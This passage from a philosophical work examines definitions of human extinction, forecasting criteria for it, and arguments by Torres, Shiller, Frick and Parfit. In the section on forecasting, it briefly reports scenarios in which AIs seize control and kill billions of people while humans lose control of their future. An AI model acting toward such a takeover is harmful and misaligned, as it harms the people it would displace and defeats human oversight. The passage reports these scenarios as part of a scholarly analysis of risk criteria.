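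People also disagree about whether someone survives being uploaded or is killed and replaced by a copy. The answer changes what the verdicts in the table mean, but not the verdicts themselves. If people survive uploading, then on the terminal pair humanity goes extinct without anyone dying. If they don't survive, then on Ord's pair humanity continues even though every human being has died. For someone deciding whether to be uploaded, whether they would survive matters far more than whether humanity continues.

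All four pairs treat uploads and artificial successors alike. Someone who thinks humanity would continue in uploads, but not in machines that weren't copied from humans, therefore needs a different definition, perhaps one that requires a successor's mind to come from a human mind. In a paper on existential risk, Lavazza suggests that humanoid robots could use machine learning to imitate our salient characteristics and so pass on what is valuable about us. An algorithm might choose which characteristics they needed. These robots would be hard to classify under that definition, because their traits would come from human beings but none of them would be a copy of anyone.

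Ord's pair and the final pair can also lead to different verdicts if we change the machines. On the final pair, Torres's paperclip machine counts as our successor, so humanity has not undergone final extinction. But if no moral argument could ever influence the machine, it isn't a moral agent, and humanity is extinct on Ord's pair.

### Whether consent matters

Suppose everyone chooses to upload after years of public debate, and nobody suffers. Now suppose a government uploads everyone by force. The biological species ends in both cases, and each of the four pairs of definitions gives the same verdict on both, because the verdict depends on who exists afterwards and not on how the change happened. Similarly, a doctor can establish that a man is dead without knowing whether somebody killed him. Most people would still judge the two cases very differently.

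Ord's pair of definitions has the unpleasant consequence that if our artificial successors are moral agents who murdered us, humanity survives in them. Someone who can't accept that could adopt Mogensen's suggestion that future people count as human only if the changes leading to them meet certain conditions. If consent were one of these conditions, humanity would survive the voluntary uploading but not the massacre.

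She would then have to say who must consent, and to what. People who agree to a mass sterilization have consented to the end of humanity, but if the procedure kills them ten years later, they haven't consented to their own deaths. Humanity could also die out without anyone being forced to do anything, even though millions of people wanted it to last and raised large families. Torres points out that the population will eventually disappear if fertility stays below replacement level, even if some people go on having children.

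### A thousand empty years

The revival case has some basis in existing technology. According to *Embryo endgames*, a Cambridge University Press post on Matthew Edwards's plan to repopulate the Earth after a mass extinction, babies have been born from embryos frozen for a few decades, and in theory storage could last for thousands or even millions of years. The main missing technology is an artificial womb that can carry an embryo to birth. The systems developed so far support only very premature young, and surgeons have to attach the umbilical cord.

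On every pair except Finneron-Burns's, extinction has to be permanent, so humanity was never extinct. But a machine monitoring the embryos in year 500 could not establish that. If a power failure in year 999 ruined every embryo and no other source of human life remained, then on the terminal pair humanity would have been extinct since the last death. On the pairs that count successors, the verdict could depend on what the machine was. Edwards imagines androids in place of adult crews. If such androids had taken our place in the meantime, the final pair would not count humanity as extinct even after the power failure. On Ord's pair, humanity would have existed throughout if the androids were moral agents.

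Under Finneron-Burns's pair of definitions, humanity is extinct for 1,000 years and may still be extinct when the first children are born. Nautilus' *Is Talking About De-Extinction a Moral Hazard?* asks who would teach the new people. Without human teachers, they might start from nothing, like one of Frick's generations, and could take a long time to develop a culture. The article also says that they would still be "extinct in the wild", because they would have to live in artificial habitats. That seems a poor test for human beings, since most of us already live in towns, which are artificial habitats too.

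Suppose everyone escaped a plague by sleeping in machines for 1,000 years. There would be living humans throughout, so humanity would clearly survive on the other pairs of definitions. It is harder to say whether it would survive on Finneron-Burns's pair. The sleepers still have the capacity to reason and flourish, in the sense that they will do both when they wake, but nobody does either for 1,000 years. If the capacity is enough, humanity survives, but then it probably survives in Hell on Earth too.

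### When a verdict seems wrong

When a pair of definitions gives a verdict that seems wrong, that doesn't always mean the definitions are wrong. One can change the definition of humanity or of extinction, or accept the verdict and call the case a different kind of disaster.

Suppose someone who holds the terminal pair dislikes what it implies about slow evolution. She could change that result by widening "humanity" to include all our biological descendants, or by making "extinct" stricter so that it requires that we leave no successors. But the stricter "extinct" also implies that we avoid extinction in the paperclip machine case, while the wider "humanity" doesn't. To notice such differences, she has to work through all the other cases again after each change. If she likes neither result, she can keep the original pair and accept that slow evolution ends our species without a disaster.

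The objection to a verdict can show which definition to revise. In slow evolution, people disagree about whether the descendants are still us, which is a reason to reconsider "humanity". In Last Man Standing, everyone agrees that the couple are human, but we are troubled that they can't recover. Anyone who wants to say that humanity is already extinct in that case should therefore change the definition of "extinction", perhaps by adopting the functional sense. That would give Finneron-Burns's verdict without requiring a decision about whether the couple are happy or have a culture.

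We should accept that humanity survives in Hell on Earth, because the people are human, there may be billions of them, and they are still having children. Their lives are terrible, but that is no reason to change the definition of humanity or of extinction. We should call the case a catastrophe other than extinction, and if the misery is permanent, the existing term "existential catastrophe" covers it.

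Suppose that after fifty years of Hell on Earth, a plague kills everyone. Under Finneron-Burns's pair of definitions, the plague doesn't end humanity, because humanity ended fifty years earlier. Yet the plague does end something. She observes that extinction would relieve everyone of their suffering and spare anyone else from it. People in that world who thought humanity should not continue would, like Benatar, need a definition that let them say so.

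A defender of Finneron-Burns could reply that the definition affects what people try to prevent. If Hell on Earth doesn't count as extinction, a government that promised to prevent extinction could keep its promise by making everyone wretched. The worry has some basis, since near the end of her paper she considers whether preventing extinction from climate change might require sacrifices so great that people suffered for the sake of the species. On her definition, a policy that made everyone wretched could never count as saving humanity.

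The worry is a reason not to make survival the only goal. The government should promise both that people will survive and that their lives will be worth living, so that voters can see which promise it has broken. If "extinct" covered both failures, rescuers who heard that humanity was extinct wouldn't know whether anyone was still alive.

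## Writing a criterion that forecasters and judges can apply

Someone who asks for a forecast of human extinction has to write a resolution criterion in advance, because other people will give numerical forecasts and somebody must later decide who was right. A philosopher can leave a definition vague at the edges and deal with unclear cases as they come up, but a resolution criterion has to settle who is human, what it takes for them to be extinct, and how anyone will find out.

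On the forecasting website Metaculus, jzima (2017) asked for such a forecast in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, a question that opened in November 2017 and closes in January 2100. Its rule is only a few lines long, but each part has a different purpose.

| Part of the rule | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Humans are biological creatures | Humanity |
| They descend from people of about the year 2000 through a chain of live births from mothers | Humanity |
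| Or they could have viable offspring with people of about the year 2000 | Humanity |
| One living human anywhere in the observable universe makes the answer "no" | Extinction |
| The operators of Metaculus must know of that human | Evidence |

### What each clause decides

The rule doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*, so nobody has to choose among the twenty or more definitions of a species. It starts from the people alive around 2000, whom everyone agrees are human, and counts any biological creature related to them by ancestry or by a kind of likeness, the ability to have offspring with them. A creature needs only one of the two. A woman born infertile in 2080 qualifies by ancestry. An ordinary child from an artificial womb has no unbroken chain of live births but qualifies by likeness.

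Uploads and artificial minds don't count, and the rule names both to remove any doubt. If everyone uploaded, the answer would be "yes".

The fourth part applies the last-member rule on a single day. It doesn't require extinction to be permanent, and successors don't affect the answer. If everyone died in 2050 and machines raised healthy children from frozen embryos in 2090, the answer would be "no". If the machines waited until 2101, the answer would be "yes", and the new children would not change it.

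The last part concerns what the judge knows. If a family survived in a sealed bunker that nobody had heard of, the question would still resolve "yes". That would be a serious fault in a definition of extinction, but a judge can only use the evidence she has. The clause also keeps the question answerable. The identical humanoids of the earlier chapters could presumably have children with us, so they would be human by likeness, and nobody could ever show that none live anywhere in the observable universe.

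### Gaps in the rule

Suppose genetically engineered children belong to a different species and could never have offspring with people of our time. Under the rule, they are human if human mothers give birth to them but not if they grow in artificial wombs, even when the two groups are genetically identical. It is hard to think of a reason for wanting humanity to survive that would depend on this difference.

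A break in the chain of live births is also permanent. If one whole generation grows in artificial wombs, none of its descendants can qualify as human by ancestry, even if they all return to ordinary pregnancy. They count as human only while they could still have offspring with people from around the year 2000. A neighboring population with an unbroken chain could change just as much and still count as human.

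The ancestry clause sets no limit on how much descendants can change. The small-brained foragers in the earlier example would still count as human after several million years, as long as their mothers bore live young. This hardly matters for a question about 2100, but anyone who copied the clause into a question without a date would be deciding, perhaps without noticing, that gradual change can never end humanity.

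The rule has smaller gaps too. Horses and donkeys have viable offspring (mules), so the second test can include members of another species. Neanderthals had children with our ancestors, so a Neanderthal cloned from ancient DNA would probably pass. The rule also leaves unclear whether a frozen embryo counts, or whether someone with a largely electronic brain is still a biological creature.

*STAT 165 Final Project* (Bobick and Mackin, 2024) makes different choices in forecasting the year in which Earth's population will fall to 400 million. It counts only *Homo sapiens* and excludes hybrids. People with artificial hearts count, but people who can't live without an electronic brain implant don't. Neither do people who have settled permanently on other planets, even when they visit Earth. The question would therefore have the same answer whether humanity had moved to Mars and prospered or had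 nearly been wiped out by a plague. That is acceptable for a question about Earth's population, but it would badly mislead a reader who thought the question was about survival.

### Counting fewer than 5,000 as extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, used a different rule. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament defined "extinction" as a fall in the human population below 5,000, so it didn't require everyone to die, and a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Black Death may not qualify as a catastrophe, because it killed about a fifth of the world's people over decades.

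The tournament's threshold of 5,000 people has a practical advantage, because if 4,000 people are left, one of them can record that the event has happened. No human could ever truthfully record a "yes" under the Metaculus rule. But a "no" is easier to establish under that rule, since hearing one stranger on the radio is enough. A judge of the tournament's question would need to find 5,000 people or show that there weren't that many, which would be hard in a world without working governments.

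Neither rule takes the end of births into account. Swanson and Tayman (2025) project that humans could be extinct by 2394 if the present decline in birth rates continues, or around 2359 if the loss of working-age people makes services collapse. They also consider a scenario in which births stopped in 2024, and the last death still comes after 2100. In that scenario, everyone alive at the start of 2100 would be at least 75 and the species would be certain to die out, yet the Metaculus answer would be "no", and the tournament's probably would be too. A question that dates the end by the last birth would give a very different result. AdamK asks one in *How many years after 2018 will the last human being be born?*, which 124 people had answered by January 2025.

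### What supports the number 5,000

The best argument for a threshold comes from the minimum viable population, the smallest population with a good chance of lasting for a stated time. This number depends on what counts as a good chance and how long the population has to last.

Part of the reasoning is genetic. In each generation, a population loses by chance about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation, where N is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealized, randomly breeding population that would lose variation at the same rate. An effective size of 50 means a loss of about 1 percent per generation, and an effective size of 500 means about 0.1 percent. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed 50 as the minimum for the short term and 500 for the long term.

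The effective size is usually much smaller than the head count, because some individuals never breed and others have many young. If the effective size is a tenth of the head count, a common estimate for wild animals, then an effective size of 500 requires 5,000 individuals. The ratio is probably higher for humans, which would lower the threshold.

A second argument comes from surveys of other species. In 2007 the ecologist Lochran Traill and colleagues pooled published estimates for 212 species and found a median minimum viable population of 4,169. Other ecologists objected that no single number can serve as a general rule, because estimates vary too much, even between populations of the same species.

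Estimates for humans vary just as much. The range Torres mentions, 150 to 40,000, matches two calculations for starship crews. The anthropologist John Moore arrived at the low figure in 2002 by assuming a healthy crew that planned its marriages and traveled for about two centuries. Cameron Smith, also an anthropologist, arrived at the high figure in 2014, partly because he wanted the crew to be able to survive a disaster on the way. Survivors of a global catastrophe would not be carefully selected, as Moore's crew was, and would not have a starship's supplies.

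A few very small populations have grown. Fewer than thirty people, the *Bounty* mutineers and their Tahitian companions, settled on Pitcairn Island in 1790, and by 1856 nearly two hundred lived there. But they had fertile land, and ships began to visit. We also hear more about islands like Pitcairn than about those where everyone died.

A threshold of 5,000 people is reasonable, but nothing about humans favors it over 1,000 or 20,000. Like any threshold, it is only a proxy for a population's capacity to recover.

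A much higher threshold would be harder to defend. In October 2025 a Metaculus question asked whether extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100. The 44 forecasters gave extinction a 22 percent chance. If they are right, people would probably survive for at least 20 years after a rule with that threshold had counted humanity as extinct.

### Wider outcomes are harder to write down

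Some people want forecasts of existential catastrophe and not only of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to write a criterion for this in April and May 2023. In an exercise that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call an adversarial collaboration, 11 people who were skeptical of the risk from AI worked for eight weeks with 11 who were concerned about it. An existential catastrophe, in their criterion, meant that humanity went extinct or suffered an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse was unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, either of two things remained true for a million years without a break:

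- The world's annual economic output was below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars.
- The human population was below one million.

They had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition. In a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg writes that they struggled to find satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" and especially for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A judge can count people, at least in principle, but to judge whether humanity has lost its potential, she would need to know what it could otherwise have achieved.

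Their numbers are precise, but nobody could confirm an unrecoverable collapse for a million years. In that time, a small, isolated population could also evolve into another species, and the judge would have to decide whether its members still counted towards the human population. A near date normally avoids this problem. Under the limit on economic output, a large population of contented medieval farmers would also meet the definition if they never industrialized, because the world probably produced less than $1 trillion a year for nearly all of history.

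In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that the criterion covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI. In one of his cases, AIs seize control and kill billions of people, but the economy grows rapidly and the population never falls below a million. Humans have lost control of their future, yet neither condition is met. In another case, the AIs leave fewer than a million people alive but preserve some frozen and later give humanity a modest share of resources. Because the population then recovers, its fall below a million doesn't count under the criterion.

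Greenblatt also says he counts humanity's chosen successors as human, even if they are emulated minds. The limit of one million people means something different to him than to someone who uses the Metaculus definition of a human, so a criterion with an exact threshold still needs a definition of humanity.

Rosenberg replied that his team had relied on advisers from the concerned side, who thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of what worried them. That is a sensible way to choose a criterion when nobody can write a better one, as long as readers remember what the criterion leaves out.

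### What forecasters have predicted

Two more Metaculus questions set their own criteria. lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, uses the tournament's threshold but counts only falls that AI causes. The question carries the label of a project in which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their views about AI risk. will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, counts the five years from the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do. The tournament's figures come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

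| Source | What counts as "yes" | Forecasters | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jzima | No known living human at the start of 2100 | About 1,800 | October 17, 2025 | 1% |
| will_aldred | Humans extinct five years after AGI | 142 | October 28, 2025 | 2% |
| lbiii | AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 76 | October 29, 2025 | 2% |
| Persuasion tournament | Population below 5,000 by 2100, from any cause | 80 superforecasters | 2022 | 1% |
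| Persuasion tournament | The same | 89 experts | 2022 | 6% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 11 skeptics | 2023 | 0.12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | The same | 11 concerned participants | 2023 | 20% |

Comparing the rows can't establish, for example, that the 5,000 threshold doubles the risk, because each row comes from different people. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and far fewer chose the narrower ones. The organizers of the adversarial collaboration chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent reflects that selection as well as the participants' beliefs.

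Rounding can also make forecasts seem to conflict. If AGI arrived before 2095 and humans were extinct five years later, they would be extinct by 2100 unless someone brought them back. A 2 percent chance that humans are extinct five years after AGI and a 1 percent chance that they are extinct by 2100 therefore seem to imply that AGI is no more than 50 percent likely by 2095. But if the 1 percent was rounded from 1.4 and the 2 percent from 1.5, that limit rises to about 93 percent and the conflict nearly disappears. Individual forecasts also vary widely around the middle one. Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* also showed 1 percent in January 2025, with a range from 0.1 to 8 percent.

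To measure the effect of changing the criterion, we need the same people to answer under both versions. Rosenberg's team came close to this when they also asked about the chance that more than 60 percent of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median rose about eightfold, from 0.12 percent for existential catastrophe to 1 percent, while the concerned group's rose from 20 to 32 percent. The concerned group's median was still more than thirty times the skeptics' under either criterion, so most of their disagreement wasn't about the wording.

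The team also asked for the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. The two groups nearly agreed on this much wider question, even though they disagreed enormously about extinction this century.

### One set of beliefs under four criteria

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to five ways the world might be at the start of 2100. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The five outcomes are mutually exclusive, and the remaining 93 percent covers worlds where humanity carries on more or less as it is. We also assume that no group that dies out ever comes back.

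| Outcome | Invented probability | Final extinction | Metaculus rule | Terminal extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Terminal, with a 5,000 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dead, no successors | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All dead, digital successors | 3% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified descendants of another species, by live birth, have replaced us | 2% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.5% | No | No | No | Yes |
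| People alive without reason or culture | 0.5% | No | No | No | No |
| **Chance of extinction** | | **1%** | **4%** | **6%** | **6.5%** |

This forecaster can truthfully put the chance of human extinction at 1 percent or at 6.5 percent without changing her mind about what will happen. Finneron-Burns's definition would also count as extinction a future in which people survive without reason or culture. The forecaster's estimate is then 6.5 percent if the small remnant still flourishes and 7 percent if it doesn't.

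The Metaculus figure depends on how the modified descendants are born. If they grow in artificial wombs and can't have offspring with people from around the year 2000, they aren't human under the rule, and the figure rises from 4 to 6 percent. The criterion also affects which policies seem to work. A treaty that moved two percentage points of probability from "all dead, digital successors" to ordinary survival would halve the Metaculus figure but leave the chance of final extinction at 1 percent.

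Organizers could avoid some of this trouble by asking for the probability of each outcome separately, so that readers could add up the probabilities of the outcomes they count as extinction. Forecasters would have to answer more questions, and few of them can reliably tell a 0.5 percent chance from a 1 percent chance. But readers could still see the larger differences, such as whether forecasters consider digital successors likely.

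### How biologists establish an extinction

A criterion also needs a standard of proof. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the best-known list of threatened species, classifies a species as extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt" that its last individual has died. Biologists can presume this only after searching its known and expected habitats thoroughly, at suitable times of day and year, without finding a living individual. The search must also last long enough to suit the species' life cycle, so a tortoise requires a longer search than a butterfly.

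The statistician Andrew Solow showed in 1993 how to draw a conclusion from a long gap in sightings. Suppose people recorded a bird species ten times during the first 50 years of a 75-year period, and never in the last 25. If the species survived and was equally likely to be recorded at any time, each sighting had a two-thirds chance of falling in the first 50 years. The chance that all ten did is (2/3)¹⁰, about 1.7 percent. So either the gap arose by an unlikely chance, or the species became rarer, harder to find or extinct.

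The calculation is reliable only if people kept looking equally hard in the right places, and they often don't. Attenborough's long-beaked echidna, an egg-laying mammal from New Guinea, went unrecorded for about sixty years until researchers found it in November 2023. A sea snail that scientists had described from fossils in 1844 turned up alive in 2019. Biologists call these Lazarus species.

Declaring an extinction too early can also help to cause one. Ornithologists believed that the Cebu flowerpecker, a small Philippine bird, had died out when loggers cleared its forests. That belief weakened the case for protecting the few patches of forest that remained, until birdwatchers found the bird there in 1992. Conservationists call this the Romeo error, because Romeo kills himself when he wrongly thinks Juliet is dead. Rescuers would make the same error if they called off a search while people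 were still waiting in a bunker.

Humans are much easier to detect than flowerpeckers. Cities are lit at night, and survivors with a radio would probably try to use it. Twenty years without lights or radio signals would be strong evidence that no large population remained, but only weak evidence against the survival of a village that avoided strangers. Bobick and Mackin assume that the population is observable, because a disaster on that scale would leave most sources of information out of date.

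### Nobody left to judge

A human judge doesn't need a survey to settle the Metaculus question, since her own existence makes the answer "no". The wording seems to allow a nonhuman judge, because it refers to the "entities" operating Metaculus.

In the invented example, the outcomes that the Metaculus rule counts as extinction have a total probability of 4%. Digital successors could judge the result in outcomes that make up three of those percentage points, but in the remaining one, nobody is left to record it. Nobody could ever record final extinction, because if any successor able to judge existed, final extinction would not have happened.

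This also weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes a half-joking comment that the best strategy on Metaculus is to give extinction the lowest possible probability. A forecaster who does this gains points if humanity survives, and her score won't matter to anyone if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is 5 percent, reports a probability q, and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. Her expected penalty is 0.05(1 − q)² + 0.95q², which is smallest when q is 0.05, so she does best by reporting what she believes. But if nobody imposes the penalty after extinction, the first term disappears, and she does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes.

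Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. For its long-range questions, the persuasion tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The organizers can pay these rewards without waiting to see whether humanity goes extinct. But this method measures agreement among forecasters, so they will score well even if they all misread the criterion in the same way.

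## Checking arguments about extinction for shifts in meaning

Even a well-matched pair of definitions can't help if an author uses one pair in a premise and another in the conclusion. Consider an invented argument for uploading everybody:

1. Nearly everyone wants to prevent human extinction.
2. If everyone uploaded, no plague or famine could cause human extinction.
3. Therefore, nearly everyone has a reason to want everyone to upload.

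A reader can check the argument by writing out what "human" and "extinction" mean in each premise, seeing whether the meanings stay fixed, and restating the conclusion with the definitions in place. If "human" means *Homo sapiens*, the second premise does not support the conclusion, because universal uploading would itself end the species. If "human" includes uploads, the second premise may be true, but the first then means that nearly everyone would be content for uploads to outlive us, which nobody has shown. Few people who accepted the first premise would accept the restated conclusion, that nearly everyone has a reason to want *Homo sapiens* to disappear as long as digital minds take its place.

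A shift in meaning doesn't always ruin an argument, because the author may have reasons for treating the two meanings alike and can add those reasons as a premise. An argument whose terms keep the same meaning throughout can still have false premises.

### Torres on hidden pro-extinctionism

Torres claims that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is "meaningless without further details". The speaker would have to explain what the term covers and whether they object to going extinct, being extinct, or both. Torres adds that many of the loudest opponents of extinction are transhumanists, who want to use technology to turn us into posthumans, or longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. According to Torres, they would be largely indifferent to the fate of *Homo sapiens* once posthumans existed. Torres concludes that such views are pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means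 our species.

Saying that you oppose human extinction conveys something even if you don't define the term, so "meaningless" is too strong. Someone who says "I don't eat meat" hasn't told us whether she eats fish, but we know not to serve her beef. Similarly, someone who opposes human extinction presumably opposes a plague that kills everyone and leaves nothing behind, even if we can't tell what she thinks about uploads.

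With the definitions written in, the accusation runs roughly as follows:

1. Some people want posthumans to take over from us.
2. *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world that posthumans ran.
3. Therefore, these people favor the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

The meaning of "human" stays fixed, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because people can accept a risk without favoring the outcome, as a mountaineer does with death. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that these people accept a high risk that our species will end. That is a serious charge, since the rest of us would share the risk.

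The meaning of "pro-extinctionist" shifts. Torres uses the word for the view that our species should go extinct, but elsewhere says that the most influential versions of pro-extinctionism hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Pessimists such as Benatar hold the second view, whereas transhumanists want more people, or at least more posthumans. Torres also lists transhumanism among the views on which being extinct would be a great loss, because we would never become posthuman.

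Both classifications can be correct, because some transhumanists would welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if posthumans followed but dread it if nothing did. Torres recognizes that the label depends on the definition of "human", but a reader who sees only the label may group transhumanists with Benatar.

The people Torres criticizes can reply that they have hidden nothing. Bostrom, Ord, and Greaves and MacAskill all say in print that they use "humanity" or "human" broadly. This answers the charge that they mislead their readers, but it doesn't help people who hear only that these authors want to prevent human extinction and assume that "human" has its ordinary meaning.

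They can also reply that permitting a change is different from seeking anyone's death. Greaves writes that if another kind of being replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, this "need not be a catastrophe" from an impartial point of view, provided that the new beings were intelligent and sentient, but she doesn't recommend such a replacement. A species can also end without any early deaths, if people have children of a different kind. This reply is a good defense of Greaves and Bostrom, but a weaker one for somebody who builds successors while expecting them to kill us. Someone who argues outright that we should replace ourselves can't use it to answer the charge of favoring our species' extinction.

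### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, does argue for this. His argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out many of our faults, such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that wear out.
3. We should make future generations much better off if the cost to ourselves is fairly small, even if this changes who will exist.
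4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives would produce more well-being if artificial creatures used them.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them our resources. He takes the first two premises for granted. He supports the third by comparing it with the more widely accepted principle that we shouldn't greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. Most of us think it would be wrong to keep heating the climate for profit, even if the people who suffered from it would never have existed otherwise.

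The extinction in this argument is that of *Homo sapiens*. Shiller rules out bringing it about by force or suicide. People could have artificial "progeny" in place of biological children, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. He sees no reason for the last humans to be lonely, because their artificial progeny would keep them company.

The outcome is the same as in the earlier case of artificial successors. It counts as extinction on the terminal pair of definitions and on Finneron-Burns's. It doesn't count as extinction on the final pair, or on Ord's if the creatures are moral agents. On all four, the practical advice is still to stop having biological children and build artificial ones. None of the premises mentions extinction, so changing the definition can't refute the argument or make its advice more acceptable.

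The meaning of "future generations" does shift. In the climate example, the phrase refers to future human beings, but in the conclusion it refers to artificial creatures. The duty shifts too, from one we owe to whatever descendants we have to one of choosing the kind of descendants with the best lives. Someone could accept the first duty and deny the second. Shiller tries to fill this gap with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the possible child with the best expected life. Shiller adds that it is morally irrelevant whether the child is made of silicon. This saves him from simple equivocation, but his critics will dispute this step.

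The other expression is "ourselves". If it means the people now alive, we might lose little by being replaced, but if it means humanity as something that lasts through many generations, replacement would end its existence. Shiller accepts that we are attached to our species, but he finds no strong justification for the attachment and compares it to bias in favor of one's own race or sex.

He also weakens the word "extinction" in reply to an objection about diversity. He says we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities and still follow the spirit of the proposal. Humanity would then not be extinct under the last-member rule, but it could be under the forecasting tournament's threshold of 5,000, depending on the size of the communities. More accurately, he argues that nearly all the resources that now support humans should go to artificial creatures with better lives.

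This wording also matters to people who reject the conclusion. Shiller allows that they may read his argument as a reductio, taking the conclusion to be so implausible that one of his assumptions must be false. But someone who finds the conclusion implausible because "extinction" makes her picture an empty planet has not yet found a reason to reject any of his assumptions.

### Frick's argument from final value

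Frick's view would supply the justification that Shiller couldn't find. Frick thinks that humanity has final value. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) explains that Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and that he thinks the right response to such value includes being disposed to ensure that humanity survives.

Frick thinks we have a reason to avoid extinction because valuing humanity means wanting it to last, and need not mean wanting "more instances of it". He offers this as an alternative to the view that we should avoid extinction in order to create more happy people. According to Finneron-Burns, he calls one objection to that view the Argument from Additional Lives. Suppose ten trillion people could either all live at once and then die out, or live eight billion at a time over 1,250 generations. If only the number of happy lives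 matters, the long history is no better than the short one. Frick thinks we have a reason to prefer the long one.

As an earlier chapter explained, Finneron-Burns thinks Frick must mean humans here and not humanity, and that his principle would then let us stop creating them. To test her charge, we can keep "humanity" fixed as a single whole that lasts while its members change:

1. Humanity has final value.
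2. Responding properly to a thing's final value means wanting it to last, but need not mean wanting more things of its kind.
3. Humanity can last only if new people replace those who die.
4. Therefore, we have a reason to ensure that new people are born.

On this reading, the argument doesn't equivocate. New people are new parts of humanity, not new instances of it, so the conclusion is consistent with the second premise. Finneron-Burns says that if humanity is greater than individual people, Frick must explain how to prolong it without creating more humans. But Frick doesn't need to explain that, just as someone who wants an orchestra to last doesn't need to explain how it could last without new players. Finneron-Burns's own comparison of humanity to a forest suggests this answer.

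But her criticism does reveal a gap. Frick also wants to show that we need not make humanity more numerous at any one time. Premise 2 is only that we need not want a second humanity, and this implies nothing about how large the existing one should be. He needs a further premise, that valuing a whole doesn't commit us to wanting it bigger. This is clearly true of a string quartet, which a fifth player would spoil, but less clear for forests, since people who love them often want them to spread.

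The meaning of "humanity" could also shift between a claim about its value and a claim about its survival. Frick says humanity is special because of its capacity for complex language, rational thought, art and a sense of history, among other things. Shiller's artificial creatures could have all of these. If we should preserve these capacities, whoever has them, Frick's argument gives us no reason to preserve *Homo sapiens* in particular. But humanity may instead be valuable as a particular thing, like a painting, in which case even a more gifted successor would not preserve it. Frick's comparison with works of art suggests this second reading, and his argument conflicts with Shiller's only on that reading.

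"Survival" is also ambiguous. Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, and suggests that our reason to ensure its survival would be "outweighed or cancelled" if the lives were not worth living. Fanciullo tests views of this kind with a series of possible futures. The series runs from a future in which every life is just short of worth living to one in which every life is barely worth living, and each future has one more life worth living than the one before.

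As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 lives, each worth +1 or −1, and humanity's final value adds 100. If 460 lives are good and 540 are bad, the lives add up to −80, but humanity's final value raises the total to +20. The future is then better than extinction even though most people's lives are not worth living. Fanciullo thinks defenders of additional values must either accept results like this or restrict when those values count, and that any such restriction would be arbitrary.

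Frick could accept the result, since the bad lives here are only barely bad. If he instead said that humanity survives only if it flourishes, he would be adopting part of Finneron-Burns's definition. He would still have to set a threshold for flourishing, and wherever he set it, one more bad life could end humanity.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. He expects most people to say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater, because the 1 percent who survive the first war could rebuild civilization and have descendants for a very long time.

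One percent of today's population is about 80 million people, far more than any estimate of the smallest viable population. The comparison therefore assumes that the survivors can recover. It also assumes that nothing as valuable takes our place if everyone dies.

We can make both assumptions explicit. Let D be the badness of killing everyone now alive, and F the value of the long future that peace would bring. Let r be the chance that humanity recovers from the 99 percent war and still has that future, and s the chance that successors achieve something equally valuable after the 100 percent war.

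- The difference between peace and the 99 percent war is 0.99D + (1 − r)F.
- The difference between the two wars is 0.01D + (r − s)F.

The second difference is greater only if (2r − s − 1)F > 0.98D. So if 2r − s ≤ 1, Parfit's ranking fails no matter how valuable the future is. The table uses invented numbers, with D = 1 and F = 1,000.

| Assumption | r | s | Peace to 99% | 99% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
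| Survivors certain to recover, no successors | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1,000.01 |
| Survivors as likely as not to recover, no successors | 0.5 | 0 | 500.99 | 500.01 |
| Survivors likely to recover, successors possible | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100.99 | 400.01 |
| Survivors and successors equally likely to succeed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100.99 | 0.01 |

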